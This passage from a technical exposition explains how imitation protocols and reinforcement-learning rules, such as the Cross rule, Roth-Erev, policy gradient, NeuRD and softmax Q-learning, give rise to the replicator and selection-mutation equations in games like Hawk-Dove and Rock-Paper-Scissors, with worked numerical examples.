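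Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, interpret the dissatisfaction rule psychologically. Each time an agent reviews its action, it draws a random aspiration level and switches if its payoff is below that level. Agents don't need to know the payoff matrix, the population state or even which actions exist, as long as they can see what one other agent does. But the aspiration levels have to be spread evenly over an interval that covers all the payoffs. If they cluster around a typical payoff, the chance of switching no longer falls linearly as payoffs rise, and the equation changes.

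The equation also depends on whom agents compare themselves with. A driver considering a new commute may well ask only other drivers, not people who take the train. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2024), in *Nested Replicator Dynamics, Nested Logit Choice, and Similarity-Based Learning*, kept proportional copying but made agents more likely to compare themselves with others whose actions resemble their own. An action with an above-average payoff can then become less common if its payoff is lower than those of the most similar actions, which is impossible under the replicator equation. Evolutionarily stable states still attract nearby states in their model, though at different speeds.

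### Working out what pays

Agents who can evaluate actions for themselves need not copy anyone. Under the best-response protocol, an agent whose clock rings switches to whichever action pays most against the current population state. Under the logit protocol it usually does so, but not always: it chooses action i with probability

e^(fᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ/T)

where T is the exploration temperature. At a very low T the agent almost always picks the best action, and at a very high T it picks nearly at random.

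Imitators in an all-Hawk population keep playing Hawk because they have no other strategy to copy, but the first best-responder to revise its strategy switches to Dove. A logit agent with T = 0.5 that revises its strategy switches to Dove with probability 98 per cent.

| Protocol | What the agent must observe | Can an absent action return? | Equation for dxᵢ/dt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise proportional imitation | Its own payoff, and one other agent's action and payoff | No | xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) |
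| Imitation driven by dissatisfaction | Its own payoff and one other agent's action | No | xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) |
| Imitation of success | One other agent's action and payoff | No | xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) |
| Best response | Which action pays most, counting those nobody uses | Yes, when it pays most | bᵢ − xᵢ, where bᵢ is 1 for the best action and 0 for the rest |
| Logit | The payoffs of all actions, at least roughly | Yes, always | e^(fᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ/T) − xᵢ |

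In Rock-Paper-Scissors, imitators circle the equilibrium forever, while best-responders and logit agents close in on it. (Whether actions that always pay less than some other die out also depends on the protocol.)

Best response is awkward because a tiny change in the population can flip everybody's choice at once. In the Stag Hunt with exactly two-thirds hunting stag, both actions are best. Sandholm points out that the equation has many solutions from such a state. The population may stay put, leave immediately in either direction, or wait a while and then leave.

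Logit choice is smooth, but its rest points are generally not Nash equilibria. In Hawk-Dove with T = 0.5, the population settles at about 40 per cent Hawks instead of a third. In the Stag Hunt, the number of rest points can also depend on the temperature. Gavin, Cao and Paarporn (2024), in *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function*, proved that coordination games like this one have a single rest point when choice is random enough and three when it is nearly optimal. With the payoffs used here, the number changes at about T = 0.16. At T = 0.1, the population can settle at almost no Stag or at 99 per cent Stag, with an unstable rest point at about 73 per cent. At T = 0.2, a population that starts with everyone hunting stag ends with fewer than 1 per cent doing so. Gavin and colleagues also showed that as T approaches zero, the rest points approach the Nash equilibria, and each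 has the same stability as under the replicator equation.

### Why copy in proportion to the gap?

Copying whoever does better seems natural and is simpler than copying with a graded probability. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (Schlag 1996; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1998), the economist Karl Schlag asked which rule would serve an agent that knows very little. In his model, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with random payoffs. After each round it sees the action and payoff of one other agent, but it remembers nothing from earlier rounds. It knows the highest and lowest possible payoffs, but not how likely they are, and it must use the same rule in every situation.

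Schlag called a rule "improving" if it never lowers the agent's expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever payoffs the actions yield. An improving rule must be imitative, meaning that the agent only switches to an action it has just seen. The agent's own action and the one it has seen may be equally good and all others worse, so switching to an unseen action could lower its expected payoff. The rule must also satisfy a condition on switching rates. When an i-player and a j-player observe each other, the probability that the first copies the second, minus the probability of the reverse, must be proportional to the second player's latest payoff minus the first's.

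If agents copy anyone who did better, a large population can abandon the action with the higher average payoff. Suppose a safe action always yields 3, while a risky action yields 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6, for an average of 4. A safe player who observes a risky one switches 40 per cent of the time, when the risky action yielded 10, while a risky player who observes a safe one switches 60 per cent of the time, when the risky action yielded 0. The population therefore drifts towards the safe action until nobody plays the risky one.

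Proportional imitators copy with a probability proportional to the payoff gap, here the gap divided by 10. The safe player switches with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and the risky player with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The net flow towards the risky action is 0.1, which is the difference in average payoffs divided by 10.

Proportional imitation divides by the full range of payoffs, which gives the highest copying rate that keeps every probability at or below one. Schlag showed that no improving rule raises expected payoffs faster in any situation. Some rules do equally well, including the one based on dissatisfaction. Under that rule, a dissatisfied safe player here would switch with probability 0.7 and a risky one with probability 0.6, giving the same net flow of 0.1. Schlag preferred proportional imitation because, among these equally good rules, it involves the least switching and is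 the only one that never leads an agent to copy someone who did worse.

This is a good argument for agents in that position, but most agents have more information. An agent that can remember twenty rounds can estimate averages and will soon notice that the gamble is worth taking. Schlag accepted that the best rule depends on the information available. If agents could observe expected payoffs, the best rule would be to copy whoever does better, and with full information it would be best response. With even a second observation, no single rule is best in every situation. In *Which One Should I Imitate?*, Schlag (1999) found that an agent that sees two others must sometimes copy the less successful one.

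In a game, switching to a strategy with a higher payoff also may not produce a lasting gain, because payoffs change as others switch. A cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma who copies a defector does better against the current population, but if everyone switches from cooperation to defection, each agent's payoff falls from 3 to 1.

### How far the equation can be trusted

The mean dynamic gives the expected change, but the path of a finite population also depends partly on chance. Kurtz proved the basic result connecting the two in 1970, and Sandholm states it for games. For any fixed period of time and margin of error, a large enough population will almost certainly stay within that margin of the equation's solution for the whole period. In a population of N agents, each switch moves the population state by only 1/N, so many switches happen before payoffs change noticeably, and their randomness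 mostly averages out.

Benaïm and Weibull put a number on "almost certainly". For large enough N, the probability that any action's share strays from the solution by ε or more at some point in the period is at most

2m × e^(−cε²N)

where m is one less than the number of actions and c is a positive constant. The bound shrinks exponentially as the population grows, but halving the margin of error takes four times as many agents to keep the same bound. The constant c also depends on how long the period is and falls steeply as it lengthens, so a population large enough for a guarantee over ten units of time may be far too small for one over a hundred. (Their theorem needs switching rates that change smoothly, which leaves out best response, though later work covers that case.)

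For example, when dissatisfied imitators play Hawk-Dove with K = 2, the share of Hawk near the equilibrium typically fluctuates by about 7 percentage points around one-third with 100 agents, and by about 0.7 points with 10,000.

There is no such guarantee over unlimited time, and the equation can be completely wrong. Chance will eventually eliminate either Hawk or Dove from any finite population of these dissatisfied imitators, whereas the equation keeps the share of Hawks at one-third forever. With ten agents, starting near the equilibrium, this takes about 10 units of time on average, or some forty reviews per agent if clocks ring four times per unit. With a hundred agents, it takes more than a hundred billion units. Benaïm and Weibull prove that such waiting times grow at least exponentially with population size, and they suggest that the problem may have little practical importance for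 large populations, but it is important for a group of ten.

Protocols with the same mean dynamic can behave differently in the long run. Proportional imitators who compared exact expected payoffs would only move towards the action with the higher current payoff, so in Hawk-Dove they would hover around one-third and never lose either action. Logit agents, by contrast, always have some chance of choosing each action, so given enough time the population keeps returning to every possible state. In the Stag Hunt, it would eventually move from hare to stag and back.

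### Reading the rule off the trend

Suppose the replicator equation perfectly fits a long record of the shares of Hawk and Dove in a large population. Births and deaths could have produced that record, as could any of the three kinds of imitation, or agents who adjust to their own payoffs without observing anyone else. The fit rules out some protocols, including best response, but it can't distinguish between protocols that produce the same equation.

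Records of who switched, and when, would distinguish the switching rules much better. If agents compare average payoffs, proportional imitators never switch to the lower-paying action, whereas about 43 per cent of switches by dissatisfied agents in the half-Hawk population are to that action. An experimenter could also remove an action and see whether it comes back, which would distinguish copying from evaluation, but not one kind of copying from another.

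The distinction matters when the information available to agents changes. If an employer forbids staff to discuss their pay, proportional imitators lose the information they act on and stop switching, while dissatisfied imitators would carry on as before because they never used it.

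## How reinforcement learning yields the replicator equation

An agent that responds only to its own payoffs can follow the replicator equation without copying other agents or even knowing they exist. The symbols then describe that one agent. Here xᵢ is the probability that the agent chooses action i, fᵢ is that action's expected payoff against the other players' current behavior, and f̄ is the agent's own average payoff.

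How well the equation fits depends on the learning rule. One rule follows it exactly in continuous time. Some older rules from psychology and economics follow it on average, for a while, if they take small steps. Softmax policy gradient, which underlies much of modern deep reinforcement learning, has a formula that closely resembles the replicator equation but changes the policy quite differently.

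### The Cross rule

The economist John Cross proposed the simplest of these rules in 1973, building on earlier work by the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller. Payoffs have to lie between 0 and 1. After playing action i and receiving payoff u, an agent with learning rate α makes these changes:

xᵢ → xᵢ + αu(1 − xᵢ)

xⱼ → xⱼ − αuxⱼ for every other action j

Any payoff above zero makes the action just played more likely. A poor payoff does this too, only by less.

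Suppose that action A gives a reward of 0.9 and action B gives 0.3, that the agent plays A with probability 0.4, and that α = 0.1. If the agent plays A, the probability of A rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.054, to 0.454. If it plays B, the probability of A falls by 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.012, to 0.388. The expected new probability of A is 0.4 × 0.454 + 0.6 × 0.388 = 0.4144.

The replicator equation gives the same number. The average payoff is 0.54, so A grows at a rate of 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.54) = 0.144 per unit of time. One round at this learning rate counts as 0.1 units of time, so the increase is 0.0144.

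This works for any number of actions. The agent plays i with probability xᵢ, which raises xᵢ by αfᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on average, and plays each other action j with probability xⱼ, which lowers xᵢ by αfⱼxᵢ. So the expected change in xᵢ is

αxᵢfᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − αxᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼfⱼ = αxᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Each action's probability rises when the agent plays it and falls when the agent plays something else. The average payoff appears only when we add up these increases and decreases. The agent never calculates it or compares one action with another.

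Games with payoffs outside the range from 0 to 1 need rescaling first. For Hawk-Dove, adding 2 to every payoff and dividing by 4 is enough. The division slows learning to a quarter of its speed. The added constant cancels out of the expected step, but it still affects the individual steps. If A's payoff were 0.6 and B's were 0, the agent above would move to 0.436 after playing A and stay at 0.4 after playing B. The expected result would still be 0.4144, but the individual results would vary less.

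### Small steps, finite time

No single round takes the agent to 0.4144. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, showed when the expected step is nevertheless a good guide to what the agent does. As α shrinks towards zero, the agent's policy over a fixed length of time converges to the solution of the replicator equation from the same starting point. A period of ten units, for example, amounts to 10/α rounds. The result depends on both the steps becoming small and the length of time staying fixed.

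An agent with a small learning rate α stays close to the curve given by the replicator equation because, as in large populations of imitators, the randomness of many small steps mostly averages out. The remaining scatter is proportional to the square root of α, so an agent with a learning rate a hundred times smaller strays about a tenth as far from the curve.

In a game, every learner gets its own equation, and the payoffs in it depend on the policies of the others. This changes the outcome of Hawk-Dove when the same two agents always play each other. If x and y are their probabilities of playing Hawk, then, up to a constant factor in speed,

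dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 3y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 3x)

The state where both agents play Hawk a third of the time is still a rest point. But if the first agent plays Hawk a little more often than that, the second learns to play it less, which makes Hawk more rewarding for the first. One agent ends up always playing Hawk and the other always playing Dove, even though a single population with the same payoffs returns to one-third Hawk.

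The restriction to a fixed length of time matters. In the example with actions A and B, suppose the agent currently plays A, the better action, only 5 per cent of the time. Under the replicator equation, A still takes over. But each time the agent plays B, the probability of A shrinks by 3 per cent of its current value, to 0.0485, then 0.0470 and so on. These probabilities shrink so fast that their sum never exceeds about 1.67, however many rounds the agent plays. Multiplying together the chances of choosing B in every round gives an 18 per cent probability that the agent never plays A again.

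With α = 0.01, that chance falls to about one in twenty million, but it is never zero, whether an agent chooses alone or plays a game. Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, cite Börgers and Sarin's result that learners with a constant step size can settle on a pair of pure actions that is not a Nash equilibrium. Ianni (2011), in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibria through Reinforcement*, argues that players who are already close to a strict Nash equilibrium should end up learning it, and points out that the Cross rule fails this basic requirement.

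If all payoffs are above zero, every round changes a Cross learner's policy unless the policy is already pure, so the agent can't settle on any mixture of actions, including a mixed equilibrium. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, solutions of the replicator equation cycle forever, and a Cross learner follows the cycle for a while and then leaves it.

### Steps that shrink with experience

The economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev used a different rule in 1995 to explain how people play games in the laboratory. Their agent keeps a running total, called a propensity, for each action, and chooses each action with probability equal to its propensity divided by the sum of all propensities. After each round, the agent adds the payoff to the propensity of the action it just played.

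Ianni describes this as drawing from an urn of coloured balls. Suppose the urn holds four balls for A and six for B, so the probability of A is 0.4. If the agent draws A and receives 0.9, A's share becomes 4.9/10.9, or about 0.450. If it draws B and receives 0.3, A's share becomes 4/10.3, or about 0.388. The Cross rule with α = 0.1 gives almost the same results. But every payoff adds to the urn, which holds at least 310 balls after a thousand rounds, so one more payoff then has at most about a thirtieth of its original effect. Psychologists call this slowing of learning the power law of practice.

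If Q is the total number of balls, the expected change in xᵢ is approximately

xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)/Q

so the replicator equation is back, but with a learning rate of 1/Q that depends on the agent's own history. An agent with high payoffs fills its urn quickly and soon learns more slowly than an opponent with low ones. Adding 10 to every payoff, which makes no difference to the replicator equation, would slow everyone down a great deal. For this reason Hopkins and Posch compare Roth-Erev learning with an adjusted replicator equation, due to Maynard Smith, that divides each growth rate by the average payoff. The adjusted equation has the same rest points, and in two-player games the same ones are linearly unstable, which means that small deviations in some direction grow exponentially.

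The shrinking steps also keep the agent from getting stuck on one action, as Cross learners can. If A has half a ball in an urn of ten, its chance of being drawn is again 5 per cent. If the agent keeps drawing B, its chance of drawing A after k rounds is 0.5/(10 + 0.3k). This chance also falls, but only about as fast as 1/k, so its sum over all rounds is infinite and the agent is certain to play A again eventually.

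Hopkins and Posch prove a general version. If all propensities start above zero, Roth-Erev learners have zero probability of converging to a state that is not a Nash equilibrium. In two-player games, they also have zero probability of converging to a Nash equilibrium that is linearly unstable under the replicator equation.

A learning rule with shrinking steps can still settle on the worse action. The economist W. Brian Arthur proposed a variant in which the agent rescales its propensities after every round, so that after n rounds they add up to nC for some constant C. Hopkins and Posch consider two such learners in a game where one action always gives a payoff of 2 and the other always gives 1. When C is below 1, at least one of the learners can converge to playing only the worse action. As before, this depends on how quickly the agent stops trying the better action. While it plays only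 the worse one, its chance of trying the better one falls roughly as n to the power −1/C, and for C below 1 those chances add up to a finite number. Roth-Erev learning corresponds to a power of exactly −1, the borderline case in which the sum is still infinite, so it avoids this problem.

Arthur's rule and Roth and Erev's lead to equations with the same local stability properties, so studying the equations alone could not have revealed the difference. However, Ianni finds that if Roth-Erev learners have played for long enough and are close to a strict Nash equilibrium, they stay near the replicator solution forever with a probability close to one. Solutions near such an equilibrium approach each other exponentially fast, so the effect of each chance deviation fades before many more can accumulate.

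### Disappointing payoffs

Neither rule so far lets an outcome discourage the agent from repeating an action. People do give up on actions that turn out badly, and Bush and Mosteller's theory allowed for that. One way to include it is an aspiration level. The action just played becomes more likely if its payoff exceeds this level and less likely if it falls short, in proportion to the difference. The Cross rule is the case where the aspiration level is zero and no payoff falls below it.

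With two actions, let x be the probability of A, and let m be the average shortfall across all rounds, counting zero for rounds that met the aspiration. If a shortfall moves the policy towards the other action in the same way that an excess moves it towards the action played, the expected change in x is

α[x(1 − x)(f_A − f_B) + (1 − 2x)m]

The first term is the replicator equation. The second term pulls the policy towards choosing each action half the time, and it appears whenever some payoffs disappoint the agent. An agent that mostly plays A gets most of its disappointing payoffs from A, and each one pushes it towards B, even if B is worse.

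Suppose the agent has to guess which of two lights will come on. The left one comes on 70 per cent of the time, the payoff is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and the aspiration level is 0.5. The two terms then combine to (α/2)(0.7 − x), where x is the probability of guessing left. The agent ends up guessing left about 70 per cent of the time and is right in 58 per cent of rounds, whereas always guessing left would make it right in 70 per cent.

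Rivas (2011) defines probability matching as choosing an action as often as it is the best choice. Psychologists and experimental economists have often reported it in people. In an earlier working paper, Börgers and Sarin gave conditions under which their learning model has the replicator equation as its limit. They found that when those conditions fail, a probability-matching effect appears alongside the replicator term.

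*Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (2000) examines an agent that adjusts its aspirations to the payoffs it receives. This adjustment solves only part of the problem. It helps when aspirations start unrealistically high, because the agent would otherwise remain dissatisfied with even the best action. But if payoffs vary from round to round and the aspiration level settles near their average, some payoffs will always fall short of it, so the pull towards the middle persists.

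### Exponential learning

The exact match comes from a rule that handles information quite differently. In exponential learning, the agent keeps a score yᵢ for every action and adds to it the payoff that the action yields, or would have yielded, at each moment. It then chooses by softmax, which turns scores into probabilities:

dyᵢ/dt = fᵢ

xᵢ = e^(yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ)

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016), in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, derive the replicator equation from this by differentiating. Taking logarithms first makes the algebra shorter:

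ln xᵢ = yᵢ − ln Σⱼ e^(yⱼ)

The rate of change of the left side is (dxᵢ/dt)/xᵢ. On the right, yᵢ changes at the rate fᵢ, and the logarithm of the sum changes at the rate Σⱼ xⱼfⱼ, which is f̄. So

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

This rule already runs in continuous time, so the derivation needs no averaging over chance and no limit of small steps. A version that updates in rounds, known in computer science as Hedge or multiplicative weights, gives nearly the same result. With payoffs of 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B and a learning rate of 0.1, one round adds 0.09 to A's score and 0.03 to B's. This raises the probability of A from 0.4 to 0.4145, compared with an expected 0.4144 under the Cross rule.

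The logit protocol also uses softmax, but applies it to current payoffs. A logit agent that faces fixed payoffs of 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B settles on a fixed mixture of the two. For the exponential learner, the gap between the two scores grows by 0.6 per unit of time, so the probability of B approaches zero.

The resulting equation depends on how the agent turns scores into probabilities. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm show that softmax maximises the expected score minus a penalty for concentrating on few actions, and that other penalties lead to other equations. If the agent instead plays the policy closest to its scores in Euclidean distance, then with two actions x changes at a rate of half the payoff gap, whatever the value of x. In the example, the probability of A would rise from 0.4 to 1 in two units of time, whereas under the replicator equation it approaches 1 without reaching it.

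The weakness of exponential learning is that the agent must know the payoffs of actions it didn't play. An agent that sees only its own payoff can divide it by the probability of the action it played and add the result to that action's score. An action played a tenth as often then gets increments ten times as large for the same payoff, so on average every score grows at the same rate as if the agent knew all the payoffs.

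The learning rule follows the replicator equation only on average, and a single trial can change the probabilities sharply. If the agent plays A with probability 0.01 and receives 0.9, the score of A rises by 0.1 × 0.9/0.01 = 9, which lifts the probability of A from 1 per cent to almost 99 per cent.

Even with full information, the learning dynamics match the replicator equation exactly only in continuous time. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, compare multiplicative weights with pairwise proportional imitation and with a model of biological selection. All three approach the replicator equation as the step size shrinks to zero, but with finite steps their behavior can differ drastically, even in symmetric games with two actions.

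### Why policy gradient is different

In policy gradient methods, the agent changes its policy's parameters in the direction that raises its expected payoff fastest, treating the behaviour of others as fixed. In deep reinforcement learning, the parameters are the weights of a neural network. The network outputs a number, called a logit, for each action, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the simplest case there is no network, and the parameters are the logits themselves, one yᵢ for each action.

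The expected payoff is Σⱼ xⱼfⱼ, and its slope with respect to yᵢ works out as xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄). So policy gradient changes the logits according to

dyᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

The right-hand side is exactly the replicator equation. In a single round, when the agent plays action i and receives u, the usual sampled version of policy gradient adds αu(1 − xᵢ) to that action's logit and subtracts αuxⱼ from each of the others. These are exactly the increments of the Cross rule.

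But the Cross rule adds them to the probabilities, and policy gradient adds them to the logits. To find out what happens to the policy, we have to pass the change through the softmax. With two actions, let x be the probability of A and g the amount by which A's payoff exceeds B's. The logit of A rises at the rate x(1 − x)g and the logit of B falls at the same rate, so the gap between them grows at 2x(1 − x)g. A small change in the gap changes x by x(1 − x) times as much. Policy gradient therefore gives

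dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)²g

whereas the replicator equation gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)g

The direction is the same, but the speed is not:

| Probability of A | Replicator speed, for g = 1 | Policy gradient speed, for g = 1 | Replicator is faster by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0162 | 5.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.000196 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0.000002 | 500 |

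The extra factor arises because the softmax is almost flat near a pure policy. Moving the logits therefore hardly changes the probabilities, which slows the policy down. The logits also have little effect on the expected payoff, so the gradient is small, which slows the policy down a second time.

An agent surrounded by Hawks gets 0 for playing Dove and −2 for playing Hawk. If it starts by playing Dove 1 per cent of the time, it takes 2.3 units of time to reach 50 per cent under the replicator equation and 27 under policy gradient. A higher learning rate doesn't solve the problem, because a rate that makes up for the slowdown at 1 per cent is about 25 times too high once the agent plays Dove half the time.

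With three or more actions, policy gradient can also move an action's probability in the opposite direction from the replicator equation. Suppose A has payoff 0.5 and probability 0.6, B has payoff 0 and probability 0.39, and C has payoff 1 and probability 0.01. The average payoff is 0.31, so under the replicator equation C's probability grows at a rate of 0.0069. Under policy gradient, the logit of C rises at 0.0069 but the logit of A rises at 0.114. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so C becomes less likely even though it has the highest payoff. Its probability begins to rise only once B has nearly disappeared.

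A step of softmax policy gradient amounts to working out where the replicator equation would take the policy next, then taking one gradient step towards that target in the space of logits. Near a pure policy, that step covers very little of the distance, so softmax policy gradient is not equivalent to multiplicative weights, although people understandably treat them as equivalent. Garrido-Merchán, for instance, lists softmax policy gradient as the reinforcement-learning counterpart of multiplicative weights.

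### Neural Replicator Dynamics

The slowdown matters most when an action that used to be bad becomes good, which happens often when opponents are also learning. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The opponent follows a simple fixed schedule, playing heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest.

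Over 100 rounds, an agent that always plays tails would earn 20. A learner's regret is how much less it earns than the best fixed action would have. Hedge's regret stayed nearly constant as the game got longer. Policy gradient's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even though Hennes and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each game length. When they added a third action that always forfeits the round, policy gradient's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while Hedge's was unaffected.

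Their remedy is to leave out one step of the calculation. Policy gradient differentiates the expected payoff through the softmax, and this is where the factor xᵢ in the logit update comes from. Neural Replicator Dynamics, or NeuRD, skips the softmax and moves the logits by

dyᵢ/dt = fᵢ − f̄

Subtracting f̄ from every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so this is exponential learning again, and the policy follows the replicator equation. The change affects one line of code. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for games, gives the practical benefit as updates that are no longer weighted by the policy's own probabilities.

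The equivalence is exact for an agent with a separate logit for every action and full information about payoffs. It is only approximate for a neural network, because the same weights produce the logits for many situations, and adjusting the weights for one situation changes the logits for others. The logits can also grow without limit, so Hennes and colleagues suggest capping the gap between them to avoid numerical problems.

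The method still did well in their tests. They trained neural networks on three small card games, Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Goofspiel, and reversed the payoffs at intervals without resetting the policies. Over 40 random starting points per game, NeuRD approached equilibrium faster than policy gradient in all three games and ended closer to it. The cause is clearer in the simpler tests, where the two methods differ only in the factor xᵢ. In a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors with unequal stakes, NeuRD's average policy kept approaching the Nash equilibrium, while policy gradient's stopped improving some way short of it.

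The factor xᵢ makes policy gradient slow to return to a neglected action, but later work found that it also helps limit the size of the updates. An agent that learns from the actions it actually plays has to divide by their probabilities, as the exponential learner did. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, point out that this division cancels against xᵢ in policy gradient. NeuRD lacks that factor, so the occasional trial of a rare action can produce an enormous step.

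Morrill and colleagues propose a compromise, a version of NeuRD that divides the payoff by xᵢ + η or by 1, whichever is smaller, where η is a number from 0 to 1. At η = 0 it is the original NeuRD, and at η = 1 it is nearly policy gradient. If an action has a probability of 0.01, setting η = 0.1 multiplies its payoff by about 9 instead of 100. Adding η introduces a bias, because the scores of rare actions no longer move by the right amount on average.

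The method's first tests were not very encouraging. Morrill and colleagues tried it on two standard single-agent tasks, catching a falling ball and balancing a pole on a cart. Values of η near 1 did roughly best. With those values, the method nearly matched policy gradient at catching the ball, but it was clearly less reliable without any correction. It was substantially worse than policy gradient at balancing the pole, whatever the setting. Neither task has an opponent, so the agents had little use for the ability to change their policies quickly, but the noisier updates still hurt their performance.

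Garrido-Merchán traces DeepNash, DeepMind's 2022 program for the board game Stratego, to a method called regularised Nash dynamics. The method adds a pull towards a slowly moving reference policy, which lets the current policy settle at an equilibrium. Under the plain replicator equation, the current policy doesn't settle in a game like Rock-Paper-Scissors, and only its average over time converges.

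## Exploration in Q-learning compared with mutation

Q-learning, a widely used reinforcement learning method, averages payoffs, whereas the exponential learner adds them up without limit. An average always lies between the smallest and largest payoffs, so an agent that turns its averages into probabilities by softmax keeps playing every action at least occasionally. Its policy follows the replicator equation with an added term that pushes it towards random choice. Researchers often call this term mutation, although the agent copies nothing and the mathematics differs from that of mutation in biology.

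### The selection-mutation equation

A Q-learner stores a Q-value for each action, which is its running estimate of what the action pays. After playing action i and receiving payoff u, it changes that action's Q-value by

Qᵢ → Qᵢ + α(u − Qᵢ)

and leaves the others alone. (Games with several states need an extra term for the value of the next state.) It then chooses action i with probability

xᵢ = e^(Qᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(Qⱼ/T)

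where T is the exploration temperature. Karl Tuyls and colleagues derived an equation for this agent's policy in the early 2000s, as did Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*. Suppose for the moment that every Q-value moves towards its action's current expected payoff, whether or not the agent plays that action:

dQᵢ/dt = α(fᵢ − Qᵢ)

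Taking logarithms of the softmax formula and differentiating, as for the exponential learner, gives

(dxᵢ/dt)/xᵢ = (α/T)[(fᵢ − f̄) − (Qᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼQⱼ)]

The softmax formula also allows us to replace the Q-values with probabilities, because Qᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼQⱼ equals T(ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ). If one unit of time is T/α rounds, the result is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) − Txᵢ(ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ)

With two actions, where x is the probability of A, this becomes

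dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(f_A − f_B) − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

The part without T is the replicator equation. The part with T raises the probability of any action whose log probability is below the agent's average and lowers the rest. It is called the entropy term because, on its own, it increases the policy's entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. For example, if an agent with T = 0.5 is surrounded by Hawks and plays Dove 1 per cent of the time, Dove's higher payoff raises the probability of playing Dove at a rate of 0.020, and the entropy term adds another 0.023.

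*The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games* (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2022) writes the same equation with a parameter τ, which it calls the temperature. But its agents choose completely at random when τ is zero, so τ is 1/T, and the paper's usual setting of τ = 3 means T = 1/3.

Sato and Crutchfield attribute the entropy term to forgetting. In their version, the agent adds each payoff to a stored total that decays at a constant rate α. With no decay, the entropy term vanishes and each agent follows the replicator equation exactly. With decay, the influence of a past payoff advantage on the policy fades over about 1/α rounds. The temperature affects how strongly the agent responds to the payoffs it still remembers, but not how quickly it forgets them.

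### How far the comparison with mutation goes

Tuyls and colleagues called their equation a selection-mutation model. The replicator term makes better actions more common, as selection does. The entropy term takes probability from common actions and gives it to rare ones, so that selection never finishes its work. Biologists describe mutation with the replicator-mutator equation, which has a simple form:

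dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) + M(cᵢ − xᵢ)

Here M is the mutation rate and cᵢ is the share of mutants that turn out to be type i.

Both equations can be rewritten as plain replicator equations in which each action's payoff includes a bonus for being rare. For the Q-learner the bonus is −T ln xᵢ, and for mutation it is Mcᵢ/xᵢ. With two actions, T = M = 0.1 and mutants split evenly, the bonuses are:

| Probability of the action | Bonus from exploration | Bonus from mutation |
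|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 50 |

Mutation keeps rare actions in play far more than exploration in Q-learning does. If one action's payoff is always 1 lower than the other's, that action is played in about one round in 21 under mutation, compared with about one in 22,000 under Q-learning.

This difference arises because mutations are copying errors, which occur at the same rate however badly the mutant will do, while a softmax agent tries an action less often the worse it expects the action to be. Mutation would also reintroduce an action whose probability was zero, whereas the Q-learner's equation would keep it at zero. However, softmax gives every action a positive probability when Q-values are finite.

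Exploration also has a purpose, which is to learn the payoffs of neglected actions, but the equation leaves this out. Its derivation gives the agent the current expected payoff of every action, so exploring teaches it nothing and only lowers its payoff. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, treat exploration as something the agent values by adding T times the policy's entropy to its utility. They prove that in this modified game the agent's total regret stays below a constant however long it plays. They justify the addition as the value of information about unexplored choices. But the bonus for an action depends only on its current probability, so at a given probability it stays the same however often the agent has tried the action, whereas the value of real information would fall as the agent learned.

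### Where Q-learners settle

A policy stops changing when fᵢ − T ln xᵢ is the same for every action, which means that

xᵢ = e^(fᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ/T)

Each agent then gives a softmax response to what the others do. Hussain and Belardinelli call this state a quantal response equilibrium in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (2024).

Quantal response equilibria are also the rest points of the logit protocol, so identical Q-learners with T = 0.5 who play Hawk-Dove settle at about 40 per cent Hawk instead of a third. Each agent loses little payoff as a result. Softmax maximises expected payoff plus T times entropy, so an agent with n actions loses at most T ln n compared with its best reply. Here the limit is 0.35 and the actual loss is 0.08.

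A small loss doesn't guarantee that a Nash equilibrium is nearby. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) classifies all the rest points for two players with two actions each. If both players explore, their policies always settle at a rest point. But some games with a single Nash equilibrium have extra rest points that don't correspond to any equilibrium. These appear only when the players have different temperatures, and they disappear if both temperatures become low enough or high enough.

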